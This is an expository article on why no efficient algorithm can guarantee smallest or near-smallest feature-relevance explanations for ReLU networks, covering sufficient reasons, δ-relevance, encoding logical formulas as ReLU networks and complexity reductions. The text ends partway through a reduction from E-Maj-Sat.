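# Why there are no worst-case guarantees for feature-relevance explanations of ReLU networks

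## What would a guarantee for a feature-relevance explanation promise?

A feature-relevance explanation identifies the parts of an input that determined a machine-learning model's decision, such as the pixels behind the label "cat" or the test results behind a diagnosis. Producing such explanations is a large part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complicated models understandable to the people who rely on them. Many programs produce them for neural networks, mostly by rules of thumb. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that researchers had mostly judged these programs by whether the highlighted features looked right to a human, and that nobody had formally defined what makes a feature relevant.

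A mathematical guarantee would be a better reason to trust an explanation than the fact that it looks right, but there is a limit to what can be guaranteed. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, proved that no fast algorithm can always find the smallest set of features that settles a decision, or even a set reasonably close to the smallest size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The result covers ordinary neural networks. Whether it rules out a particular guarantee depends on exactly what that guarantee promises, and several different promises go by the same name.

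### Networks, scores and relevance maps

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) a very simple step follows every layer but the last: negative numbers become zero and all others stay as they are. In symbols, ϱ(z) = max{0, z}. A network with three layers computes

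Φ(x) = W₃ ϱ(W₂ ϱ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and deeper networks continue the nesting. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The explanation problem starts after that, with a finished network and one input.

A classifier is a function, often a network, that sorts inputs into classes. Its input x has d features, such as the d pixels of an image, and its output Φ(x) is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely x is to belong to a particular class. Rounding the score gives a yes-or-no decision. Most of the theory uses the simplest case, in which every feature and the output are either 0 or 1. This restriction loses little for hardness results, because a problem that is hard in a special case is at least as hard in any wider class that contains it.

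The usual explanation of a network's decision is a relevance map, which assigns a number to every feature. For an image, one can display the numbers over the picture as a heat map. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on what the numbers mean, and that many users apply a threshold to the map anyway, for instance to mark tumour cells in a tissue image. Thresholding leaves only a set of features, and one can make an exact claim about a set.

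### Sets that settle a decision

Let S be a set of features and x_S the values of those features in the input x. S is a sufficient reason for the decision Φ(x) if no change to the other features can alter that decision, that is, if Φ(y) = Φ(x) for every input y with y_S = x_S.

The idea comes from logic. An implicant of a formula is a partial assignment that makes the formula true whatever values the remaining variables take, and a prime implicant is an implicant with nothing superfluous in it. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, brought the notion to the explanation of classifiers under the name "prime-implicant explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, changed the name to "sufficient reason" and, like Shih and colleagues, reserved it for sets with no superfluous member. Arenas, Barceló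 and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, instead let a sufficient reason contain passengers and treat minimality as a separate property. That convention is the more convenient one when the question is how much minimality an algorithm can deliver. (Some authors say "abductive explanation" for the minimal kind.)

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier that takes eight bits and outputs 1 if they contain three consecutive zeros. It outputs 1 for the input 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0. Bits 3, 4 and 5 form a sufficient reason, because the output stays at 1 whatever the other five bits are. So do bits 4, 5 and 6. No two bits are enough, because setting the other six to 1 would leave no run of three zeros. The decision therefore has two smallest sufficient reasons, and the definition does not favour either. This seems right, since the input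 contains redundant evidence.

Requiring that *no* change alter the decision is too strict to be useful for images, because of adversarial patches. These are small regions of specially designed pixels that change a classifier's output when someone pastes them into a picture. Suppose a patch over a corner of the background turns "cat" into something else. Then every sufficient reason for "cat" has to include at least part of that corner, to block the patch. The same goes for every other place where a patch would work. A sufficient reason therefore covers much of the picture, however small the cat is, and doesn't show where the cat is.

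Wäldchen and colleagues respond by tolerating a small probability of failure. Keep the features in S at their values, draw all the others at random, and ask how often the decision stays the same. The set S is δ-relevant if

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

where each bit outside S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the rest. Setting δ = 1 gives back the sufficient reason. The set of all features is δ-relevant for every δ, and every set is 0-relevant, so the interesting cases lie between. Random pixels almost never happen to form an adversarial patch, which is why the relaxation helps. The authors have a second argument, about practice: existing programs, and the tests that researchers use to compare them, already randomise the features outside a set and sample the effect. One of these programs returns "anchors", which Shih and colleagues had described as a probabilistic extension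 of their own explanations.

Both definitions concern a single decision. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with feature selection, which aims to find variables that matter across all inputs.

### Distortion and the rate-distortion function

Macdonald and colleagues put the same idea into terms that also suit a graded score. Let y agree with x on S and take its other features from a random vector with some chosen distribution. The distortion of S is half the expected squared change in the score,

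D(S) = E[ ½ (Φ(x) − Φ(y))² ],

and the rate-distortion function gives the size of the smallest set that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

R(ε) = min{ |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

The vocabulary comes from the theory of lossy data compression. The set S acts as a compressed description of the input, and D(S) measures how much the classifier's score changes when random values replace the parts of the input that S omits.

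For a binary classifier, distortion and δ-relevance measure the same thing. The squared difference is 1 when the decision flips and 0 when it does not, so its expectation is simply the probability of a flip. Hence

D(S) = ½ (1 − P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S)),

and the probability is at least δ exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. Computing R((1 − δ)/2) and finding the size of the smallest δ-relevant set are one problem.

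With graded scores, the distortion does not determine how often the decision changes. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5. If randomising the features outside S always moves the score from 0.95 to 0.55, the distortion is 0.08, but the decision never changes. If it always moves the score from 0.51 to 0.49, the distortion is only 0.0002, but the decision changes every time. A bound on distortion therefore limits the change in the score, and a reader who cares about the decision also needs to know how far the original score was from the threshold.

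The three-zeros classifier shows the trade-off in full. Counting bit strings gives the best that one can do with sets of each size:

| Size of S | A best choice | Probability that the output stays 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bits | 107/256 ≈ 0.42 | 149/512 ≈ 0.29 |
| 1 | bit 3 | 75/128 ≈ 0.59 | 53/256 ≈ 0.21 |
| 2 | bits 3 and 4 | 25/32 ≈ 0.78 | 7/64 ≈ 0.11 |
| 3 | bits 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 0 |

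Two bits are enough for δ = 0.75, so R(0.125) = 2, whereas certainty requires three. The input reads the same backwards, so bits 5 and 6 work exactly as well as bits 3 and 4. Two equally short explanations of the same decision can therefore have no features in common. Wäldchen and colleagues also note that even when the smallest set is unique, a slight change in δ can replace it with a very different one.

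### Fixing more features can lower the probability

Adding features to a sufficient reason S leaves it sufficient, because if no change to the features outside S can alter the decision, no change to the features outside a larger set containing S can either. When δ is below 1, however, adding features to a δ-relevant set can make it no longer δ-relevant.

Take the classifier Φ(y) = y₁ OR NOT y₂ and the input x = (1, 1), so that Φ(x) = 1. With nothing fixed, three of the four possible inputs give 1, and the probability of keeping the decision is 3/4. Now fix y₂ at its actual value, 1. The clause NOT y₂ is false from then on, everything hangs on the random bit y₁, and the probability falls to 1/2. For δ = 3/4 the empty set is relevant and the set that contains only y₂ is not. (Fixing y₁ instead would give certainty.)

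The reason is that y₂ = 1 is evidence against the classifier's decision. The same thing happens with the three-zeros detector. Bit 2 of its input is a 1, and fixing that bit alone lowers the probability from 0.42 to 0.31. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier and a photograph that contains both animals. Adding pixels from the dog to a set that covers the cat makes the set less relevant to the output "cat". They regard this as expected behaviour, not a fault in the definition, which is reasonable because an input can contain evidence both for and against a decision.

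It does break the obvious algorithm, though, which starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, keeping the set relevant, until no single feature can be removed. For δ = 1 the result is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is also relevant. If one were, every set between that subset and the result would be relevant too, including one that lacks just a single feature, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

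For δ below 1, the sets in between may fail. Arenas and colleagues show this with a decision tree, a classifier that checks one feature after another until it reaches an answer. Their tree has three binary features and outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. On the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. It stays 1 with probability 1/2 if any one feature is freed, but with probability 5/8 if all three are freed, because five of the eight possible inputs give 1. At δ = 5/8 the algorithm therefore cannot free any single feature, and it returns all three when the empty set would have been enough.

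### Four promises

A worst-case guarantee is a promise about an algorithm's output that holds for every network and every input in a stated class. Good average performance on a benchmark does not provide one. Suppose a program takes a network, an input and a threshold δ, and returns a set of features. Its designer could promise any of four things about that set.

The weakest promise is that the returned set is δ-relevant. This is useless on its own, since a program that always returns all d features satisfies it. It becomes useful when the set comes from elsewhere, such as a heat map, and the program has to certify it. The program then has to check a given set rather than search for one, which is difficult in its own way.

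A program could also guarantee that its set is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would leave the set insufficient. Such a set is not necessarily short. Shih and colleagues describe a small classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant with all four in her favour is admitted, and the decision has three subset-minimal sufficient reasons. One consists of work experience and grades. The other two each combine the entrance exam and first application with either work experience or grades. A program that returned either of these three-feature sets would meet the guarantee, even though a two-feature set exists.

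How much longer can they be? In another of their examples, a classifier infers a US congressman's party from 16 votes. One Republican's record has 30 subset-minimal sufficient reasons, and the shortest of them already take nine votes. Across all the decisions that this classifier can make, the lengths run from 9 to 13, so there a careless choice costs little. Nothing ensures that in general. Consider

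Φ(y) = y₁ OR (y₂ AND y₃ AND … AND y_d)

on the input that consists only of ones. The feature y₁ is a sufficient reason by itself. So is the set of all the others, and it is subset-minimal, because removing any member breaks it. It has d − 1 features where one would have been enough.

Most people probably expect a guarantee to promise that the set is smallest, meaning that no δ-relevant set has fewer features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that smaller explanations are commonly assumed in the literature to be more meaningful. That assumption is open to doubt, since a smallest set may not be unique and may surprise a human reader. Wäldchen and colleagues claim only that a good explanation should contain such a set, not that the set fully explains a decision. They want the reader to be able to conclude that the classification will very probably stay the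 same if these features are fixed.

Finally, the program could guarantee a set not much larger than the smallest. If the smallest δ-relevant set has k* features, an algorithm with approximation factor c always returns a δ-relevant set with at most c·k* features. For an image of 1,000 pixels, a factor of 2 would be excellent. Returning every pixel already achieves a factor of 1,000. In general, returning all d features achieves a factor of d, so guaranteeing that factor is trivial.

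The hardness theorems show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a smallest set, or a set within a certain factor of the smallest, for all ReLU networks. They rule out factors almost as large as the trivial one. Finding a subset-minimal set and certifying a given set are different problems, and an algorithm that fails to find the smallest set may still do well on them.

### The complexity classes

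An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an explanation program, the input includes the description of the network. Polynomial time is the usual, though rough, standard for "feasible". A polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow in practice if the power is high enough, but an algorithm whose running time doubles with every additional feature scales far worse.

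Complexity classes group yes-or-no problems by how hard they are to solve. Some are defined using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a specified kind in a single step. For example, a program could propose sets of features and use an oracle to check whether each set is δ-relevant. In the notation, a superscript gives the class of problems the oracle can solve. In the examples, δ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

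| Class | What puts a problem in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm solves it in polynomial time. | Does this network output 1 on this input? |
| NP | Every yes-answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. | Does some assignment make this formula true? (This is SAT, and the assignment is the proof.) |
| coNP | Every no-answer has such a proof. | Is this set a sufficient reason? (One altered input that flips the decision proves that it is not.) |
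| PP | A randomised polynomial-time algorithm says yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes. | Is this set δ-relevant? |
| BPP | A randomised polynomial-time algorithm is right with probability at least 2/3 on every instance. | Is this set δ-relevant, or not even (δ − γ)-relevant, if one of the two must hold? |
| NP^PP | Every yes-answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check with a PP oracle. | Is there a δ-relevant set of at most k features? |
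| Σ₂ᵖ, also NP^coNP | The question has the form "is there a choice such that for all responses a condition holds?" | Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? |

An algorithm for a problem in PP may say yes with probability only slightly above one half, and then no realistic number of repetitions can distinguish a yes from a no. For a problem in BPP, a few repetitions and a majority vote make an error as unlikely as one wishes. The two examples in the table differ in whether there is a probability gap γ. With a gap, Wäldchen and colleagues can settle the question by drawing 2 ln 3/γ² random completions, rounded up, and counting how often the decision stays the same. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 completions, whatever the number of features. Without a gap, the true probability can be so close to δ that sampling cannot determine which side it is on.

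NP^PP combines a search with a count. The standard example is E-Maj-Sat, the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's first k variables makes the formula true under most settings of the remaining variables. Nobody has proved that any of these problems lies outside P, since even P ≠ NP is unproven. But Macdonald and colleagues report that NP^PP is generally assumed to be significantly harder than either NP or PP.

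A reduction from one problem to another shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. It translates each question in the first problem, in polynomial time, into a question in the second whose answer also gives the answer to the original. A fast algorithm for the second problem therefore yields a fast algorithm for the first. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. For example, SAT is complete for NP.

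A small reduction shows the method. To test whether any assignment makes a formula F true, we add a new bit t, let the classifier be Φ = F AND t, and use the all-zeros input. The decision is 0 because t = 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly if Φ never outputs 1, which is the case exactly if no assignment makes F true. Anyone who could quickly check sufficient reasons for classifiers of this form could therefore quickly solve SAT. This classifier is a logical formula, so the argument applies to neural networks only if a ReLU network of moderate size can compute the same function.

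## How can a ReLU network compute any logical formula?

A ReLU network can compute any logical formula gate by gate, because one or two ReLUs can compute each kind of gate exactly. The resulting network is not much larger than the formula, which is enough for the hardness proofs.

### Gates from ReLUs

Take two bits, x and y. Their sum is 2 if both are 1, and at most 1 otherwise. Subtracting 1 leaves 1, 0 or −1, and ϱ turns the −1 into 0. So ϱ(x + y − 1) is the same thing as x AND y. The other gates work in much the same way:

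| Gate | Formula on 0/1 inputs |
|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x₁ AND … AND x_k | ϱ(x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)) |
| x₁ OR … OR x_k | 1 − ϱ(1 − x₁ − … − x_k) |
| x XOR y | ϱ(x + y) − 2ϱ(x + y − 1) |

In the OR formula, the ReLU gives 1 if all the inputs are 0 and gives 0 otherwise, so subtracting it from 1 gives OR. XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When x + y is 0, 1 or 2, the first term of the XOR formula gives 0, 1 or 2 and the second subtracts 0, 0 or 2, so the results are 0, 1 and 0 respectively.

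Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, uses gates like these to set the weights of whole networks by hand. The networks carry out the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Bates notes that a single neuron cannot compute XOR, so the library builds it from simpler gates in three layers. The formula in the table needs only one layer of ReLUs.

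NOT and the "1 −" in front of the OR formula contain no ReLU, so they need no extra layer. The next layer can absorb them into the weighted sum and constant it starts with. A bit can also pass through a layer unchanged, since ϱ(0) = 0 and ϱ(1) = 1.

### A formula worked through

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the correspondence with the formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR NOT x₃. The first layer of their network computes

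h₁ = ϱ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = ϱ(1 − x₃),

which are the two halves of the formula. The second layer computes g = ϱ(1 − h₁ − h₂), and the output is 1 − g. Every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1. Here is what happens on four of the eight possible inputs:

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | h₁ | h₂ | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | ϱ(−1) = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
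| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | ϱ(−1) = 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show why the ReLUs matter. Without ϱ in the first layer, h₁ would be −1 on the input 0, 0, 0, which would cancel h₂ and produce the wrong output, 0. Without ϱ in the second layer, the network would output 2 on the input 1, 1, 0.

The detector for three consecutive zeros uses seven ReLUs. Six have the form ϱ(1 − yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ₊₂), one for each group of three neighbouring bits, and each outputs 1 if its three bits are all 0. The seventh combines their outputs with OR. The six use the same weights at different positions, as in a convolutional network, the classic design for image recognition, so the encoding doesn't need an unusual kind of network.

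### How large the network becomes

Wäldchen and colleagues note that ReLU networks with weights and biases in {−1, 0, 1} can emulate Boolean circuits of comparable width and depth. Computing an AND of k inputs directly needs a bias of −(k − 1), which is outside {−1, 0, 1} once k exceeds 2. The network can instead compute the negations 1 − xᵢ in one layer and check in the next that none of them is 1, which needs only biases of 1. A gate may also use a result from many layers earlier, so the layers in between have to carry that result along.

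Suppose the circuit has d inputs, s gates and depth D, meaning that its longest chain of gates has length D. Each level of the circuit needs at most two layers of ReLUs, and each layer needs at most 2(d + s) ReLUs, one for each value and one for its negation. This gives a generous upper bound of 4D(d + s) ReLUs for the whole network. For a circuit with 100 inputs, 1,000 gates and depth 10, the bound is 44,000 ReLUs.

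For a CNF formula the depth doesn't grow at all. The first layer holds the d variables and their negations. The second has one ReLU for each of the m clauses,

vⱼ = ϱ(1 − the sum of the literals in clause j),

where a literal is a variable or its negation. This gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The third layer consists of the single ReLU ϱ(1 − v₁ − … − v_m), which gives 1 exactly if no clause is false. The whole network has three layers of ReLUs and 2d + m + 1 ReLUs, however long the formula is, and again all its weights and biases are in {−1, 0, 1}. The hard cases that Wäldchen and colleagues construct for their approximation theorem are CNF formulas with a few more layers of AND and OR around them. A fixed number of layers and bounded weights are therefore enough to represent them.

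### What "any" means

There is a difference between computing any formula and computing any function. Every function from d bits to one bit does have a ReLU network. For each input a on which the function is 1, one can add a ReLU that gives 1 on a and 0 on every other input. If a contains q ones, this ReLU is

ϱ(the sum of the bits where a has a 1 − the sum of the bits where a has a 0 − (q − 1)).

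Adding up these ReLUs gives the function. Mukherjee and Basu (2017) state in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* that one hidden layer with at most 2^d ReLUs can compute any function of d bits. For 100 bits, 2^d is more than 10³⁰. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) gives a construction that instead translates an efficient circuit for the function gate by gate. This construction also needs on the order of 2^d non-zero parameters in the worst case.

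No construction can do much better for all functions, because there are too many functions. A network layout with p weights and biases, each of them −1, 0 or 1, gives at most 3^p different networks, but there are 2^(2^d) functions of d bits. To cover them all, p has to be at least about 0.63 · 2^d, which is about 690 billion parameters for 40 bits. Even with arbitrary real weights, some functions need roughly 2^(d/2) ReLUs in a network with one hidden layer, up to factors polynomial in d. Mukherjee and Basu get this result from a bound by Wolfgang Maass on the number of functions such networks can compute.

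None of this weakens the hardness proofs, because a reduction from SAT starts with a written formula whose length counts toward the length of the problem. The network built from that formula is at most polynomially larger. A function with no short circuit has no short formula either, so it never appears as a short problem. Wäldchen and colleagues write that guarantees are infeasible for networks powerful enough to represent "arbitrary logical functions", but the proof requires only that networks of polynomial size can compute every circuit of polynomial size.

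### From circuits to networks

Suppose a fast algorithm could find the smallest δ-relevant set for every ReLU network and every input. We could then use it on any circuit by first translating the circuit into a network. The circuit and the network give the same output on every string of bits, so for every set of features, the probability that the decision stays the same is identical. The smallest δ-relevant set for the network is therefore also the smallest for the circuit. So if the circuit problem has no fast algorithm, neither does the network problem.

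Approximation factors also carry over unchanged. The translation adds ReLUs inside the network but no new input features, so d and the sizes of all the relevant sets stay the same. Wäldchen and colleagues observe that the argument also applies to any other type of classifier that can represent circuits efficiently, including Bayesian networks.

The translation also completes the small reduction from SAT with the classifier F AND t. If F is a CNF formula, the network needs only one change. In the last ReLU, the bit t takes the place of the constant 1:

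ϱ(t − v₁ − … − v_m).

The network outputs 1 exactly when t is 1 and no clause of F is false, so it computes F AND t. A program that could quickly check sufficient reasons for all ReLU networks could therefore quickly solve SAT.

The hardness result for formulas carries over only to algorithms that must work on all ReLU networks. It does not rule out an algorithm that works on every network people actually train but fails on networks built from hard formulas.

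### Inputs that are not bits

Wäldchen and colleagues prove their theorems for binary inputs, but features such as pixels and blood pressures aren't binary. The following extension to real-valued inputs is elementary, but it is not theirs. Suppose that the features outside S take independent, uniformly random values between 0 and 1. We can round each feature to the nearest bit and then feed the bits to the network that copies the circuit.

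Exact rounding is impossible. Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, showed that ReLU networks compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, that is, those made of finitely many flat pieces that join without a jump. Rounding jumps at ½. A steep ramp comes close, however:

r(x) = ϱ((x − ½)/η + ½) − ϱ((x − ½)/η − ½),

where η is a small positive number. The ramp gives 0 up to ½ − η/2, gives 1 from ½ + η/2 onwards, and rises in a straight line in between. A uniformly random x lands on the slope with probability η. Otherwise r(x) is a bit, and 0 and 1 are equally likely.

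We put a ramp in front of every input. The ramps don't change the features in S, which are already 0 or 1. The probability that at least one of the other features lands on the slope of its ramp is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (a union bound), so it is at most dη. If none does, the network gives the same output as the circuit does with random bits for those features. For every set S, the probability of keeping the decision therefore differs between the circuit and the network by at most dη.

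A probability gap γ leaves room for this error if η = γ/(4d). A set that is δ-relevant for the circuit is then at least (δ − γ/4)-relevant for the network, while a set that is not (δ − γ)-relevant for the circuit is not (δ − 3γ/4)-relevant for the network. A gap of γ/2 remains between the two cases, so an algorithm that could handle real inputs with that gap could handle circuits with the gap γ. Hardness results that hold with a gap therefore extend to real inputs. The ramp needs a large weight. With 1,000 features and γ = 0.1, its slope is 40,000. That number is short to write down, and if the weights have to stay small, the network can add up 40,000 copies of the feature instead.

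The gates still give sensible values if their inputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. AND becomes max(0, x + y − 1), OR becomes min(1, x + y), and NOT stays 1 − x. These are the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) proves that ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power, up to rescaling, as Łukasiewicz logic extended with a constant for every rational degree of truth. Such a network can therefore be turned into formulas of the extended logic, just as a formula of ordinary logic can be turned into a ReLU network. The theorem does not limit the size of the fuzzy formulas.

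### Can the network reach a given output?

The union bound works because the free features are random. It does not help if someone can choose them, because that person could choose values on the slope. For example, neither x = 0 nor x = 1 satisfies the formula (x OR x) AND (NOT x OR NOT x), but at x = ½ both clauses have the value 1, and the gates return 1 for the whole formula.

This matters for reachability, the basic problem in checking that a network is safe. The problem is to decide whether any input in a permitted range leads to an output in a given range, such as outputs that would make a car steer off the road. Katz and colleagues claimed that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, agreed but found and repaired errors in both halves of the proof.

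To show that the problem is hard, Katz and colleagues translated formulas into networks with the usual gates and added a device to exclude inputs such as ½. For each input x between 0 and 1, the device computes ϱ(ε − x) + ϱ(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and the proof requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. This was supposed to force x close to 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both terms are 0, which is a permitted result. In fact Sälzer and Lange note that every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

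ϱ(½ − x) + ϱ(x − ½) − ½,

which equals |x − ½| − ½ and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring it to be zero leaves only genuine bits.

The other half of the proof has to show that every yes-answer has a short certificate. Sälzer and Lange use a certificate that records whether each ReLU is on (passing its value through) or off (giving 0). Once this is known, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. An input that reaches the desired output could itself serve as the certificate if its real numbers had a short description, but Katz and colleagues gave no reason why they should.

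They also made the hard cases much simpler. For a formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals each, one hidden layer with 2n + m ReLUs and a single output is enough:

Σᵢ [ϱ(½ − xᵢ) + ϱ(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ϱ(1 − the sum of the literals in clause j).

With inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a positive amount for each false clause. The output can therefore reach n/2 if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. In another version, Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even if all weights and biases come from three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

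A set of features S is a sufficient reason for a decision if the network cannot reach the opposite decision while the features in S stay fixed, so checking S is a reachability problem with the answer reversed. The one-layer network gives an example with real inputs. If the decision is whether the output is below n/2, the input in which every feature is ½ gets a yes, because its output is at most 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for this decision exactly if the formula has no satisfying assignment.

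## How hard is it to find the smallest relevant set exactly?

Finding the smallest relevant set is harder than solving SAT, under standard complexity assumptions. Both problems require searching through many candidates. A SAT solver can check each assignment quickly, but checking whether even one set is relevant is a hard problem. The check has to rule out every exception when δ = 1 and count the exceptions when δ is smaller.

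### Sufficient reasons

With δ = 1, the question is whether there exists a set S of at most k features such that fixing them keeps the decision the same for all values of the other features. Such a set is called a sufficient reason for the decision.

Finding the smallest relevant set resembles a game with two moves. One player chooses the features to fix, then an opponent chooses values for all the others and wins if the decision changes. A SAT solver can look for a winning reply to one particular set, but the first player needs a set that has no winning reply, and there are a great many sets to try. This "exists, for all" form places the question in Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is strictly larger than both NP and coNP, as *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes.

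*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding the smallest relevant set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks with binary inputs, and that it stays hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. For logical formulas, Wäldchen and colleagues trace the hardness of this problem to a 1995 paper by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. Two related questions about ReLU networks are easier. Deciding whether changing at most k features can flip a decision is NP-complete, since a changed input that flips it is enough to prove that the answer is yes. Checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, and the difficulty rises to Σ₂ᵖ when a program also has to find the set.

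Barceló and colleagues start their proof from another Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem about short implicants. There is a more direct construction, which is elementary but not theirs. Take a formula F(u, r) with k variables u₁, …, u_k and some further variables r. Deciding whether some choice of u makes F true for all r is the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. We build a classifier that has two features, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each variable uᵢ of the formula, and one feature for each variable in r. Its output follows three rules, in this order:

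- If any pair has uᵢ = 1 and vᵢ = 0, the output is 0.
- Otherwise, if any pair has uᵢ = 0 and vᵢ = 1, the output is 1.
- Otherwise u and v are equal, and the output is F(u, r).

The input to explain has every uᵢ = 0, every vᵢ = 1 and every r = 0, so the output is 1. A sufficient reason of at most k features must include at least one feature from each pair, because otherwise the opponent could set that pair to (1, 0). There are k pairs, so it includes exactly one feature from each and none from r. If it includes uᵢ, the opponent's only useful reply is vᵢ = 0, and the pair then represents 0. If it includes vᵢ, the only useful reply is uᵢ = 1, and the pair represents 1. After these replies, u is fixed, and the opponent can change the output only by choosing r to make F false. A sufficient reason of at most k features therefore exists if and only if some choice of u makes F true for all r.

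For example, let F be (NOT u OR r₁) AND (NOT u OR r₂). The feature u is a sufficient reason by itself, because F is true whenever u = 0. The feature v is not, because F is false when u = 1 and r₁ = 0, whatever the value of v.

A subset-minimal sufficient reason is easier to find. The algorithm that removes one feature at a time makes one check per feature, so if a solver does the checks, the algorithm calls it at most d times. The task is still hard without such a solver. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) that finding even one subset-minimal sufficient reason is NP-hard for neural networks with binary inputs. Their networks use units that output only 0 or 1, but the proof starts from CNF formulas, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

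### The theorem for δ below 1

Lowering δ below 1 does not make the smallest set easier to find. The δ-Relevant-Input problem is to decide whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, so the result still applies if we choose 0.9 instead of 0.99.

The NP in NP^PP comes from choosing the set. With 100 binary features, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten. The PP comes from checking whether a set's probability reaches δ. Fixing ten features leaves 90 free, with about 10²⁷ possible settings. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the settings that lead to a given output is as hard for ReLU networks as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

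The theorem leaves out δ = 1 because checking a sufficient reason is in coNP, which puts the exact problem in Σ₂ᵖ for that case. A PP oracle can answer any question in coNP, so NP^PP contains Σ₂ᵖ, and researchers generally believe that NP^PP is larger. Allowing a few exceptions therefore seems to make the exact problem harder, because a program then has to count them.

Proving that the problem is hard requires a reduction from a problem already known to be NP^PP-complete. The large number of sets and settings is not enough, since a clever algorithm might avoid going through them all.

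### Three differences from E-Maj-Sat

Wäldchen and colleagues use E-Maj-Sat, which asks whether some setting of the k choice variables u makes a CNF formula F(u, r) true for more than half of the settings of the remaining chance variables r. It differs from the search for a relevant set in three ways, and the reduction removes each difference with a separate device:

| | E-Maj-Sat | Relevant sets | Device |
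|---|---|---|---|
| What one chooses | The value of a variable | Whether to fix a feature at its given value or randomise it | Two copies of each choice variable |
| Where one may choose | Only the k choice variables | Any features, up to k of them | Conditions that make other choices useless |
| The probability required | More than ½ | At least δ | An added function that shifts the threshold |

### Turning values into features

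Each choice variable again becomes a pair of features, with uᵢ = 0 and vᵢ = 1 in the input. Fixing uᵢ stands for choosing the value 0, and fixing vᵢ stands for choosing 1. There is also one extra feature, t, which acts as a coin. The new classifier is

Φ(u, v, r, t) = F(u, r) XOR ((u ≠ v) AND t),

where "u ≠ v" is true if the two copies differ in at least one pair.

If all the pairs agree, the part after XOR is 0 and the output is F(u, r). If any pair disagrees, the output is F(u, r) XOR t. Since t is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output is then 1 with probability exactly ½, whatever F is, so disagreeing pairs never help to reach a majority.

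Suppose that S contains exactly one copy from each pair. Each free copy matches the fixed one with probability ½, so all k pairs agree with probability 2^(−k). When they do, u has the chosen values. If p is the probability that F is true with those values, then

P(Φ = 1) = ½ + 2^(−k) · (p − ½).

This is above ½ exactly when p is. The formula F from the earlier example has one choice variable and two chance variables. It is always true if u = 0, and true with probability ¼ if u = 1. The table gives the results for all four ways of fixing the two copies:

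| Features fixed | Stands for | Probability that u = v | Probability of F if u = v | P(Φ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | the choice u = 0 | ½ | 1 | ¾ |
| v | the choice u = 1 | ½ | ¼ | ⅜ |
| u and v | nothing | 0 | – | ½ |
| neither | no choice | ½ | ⅝ | 9/16 |

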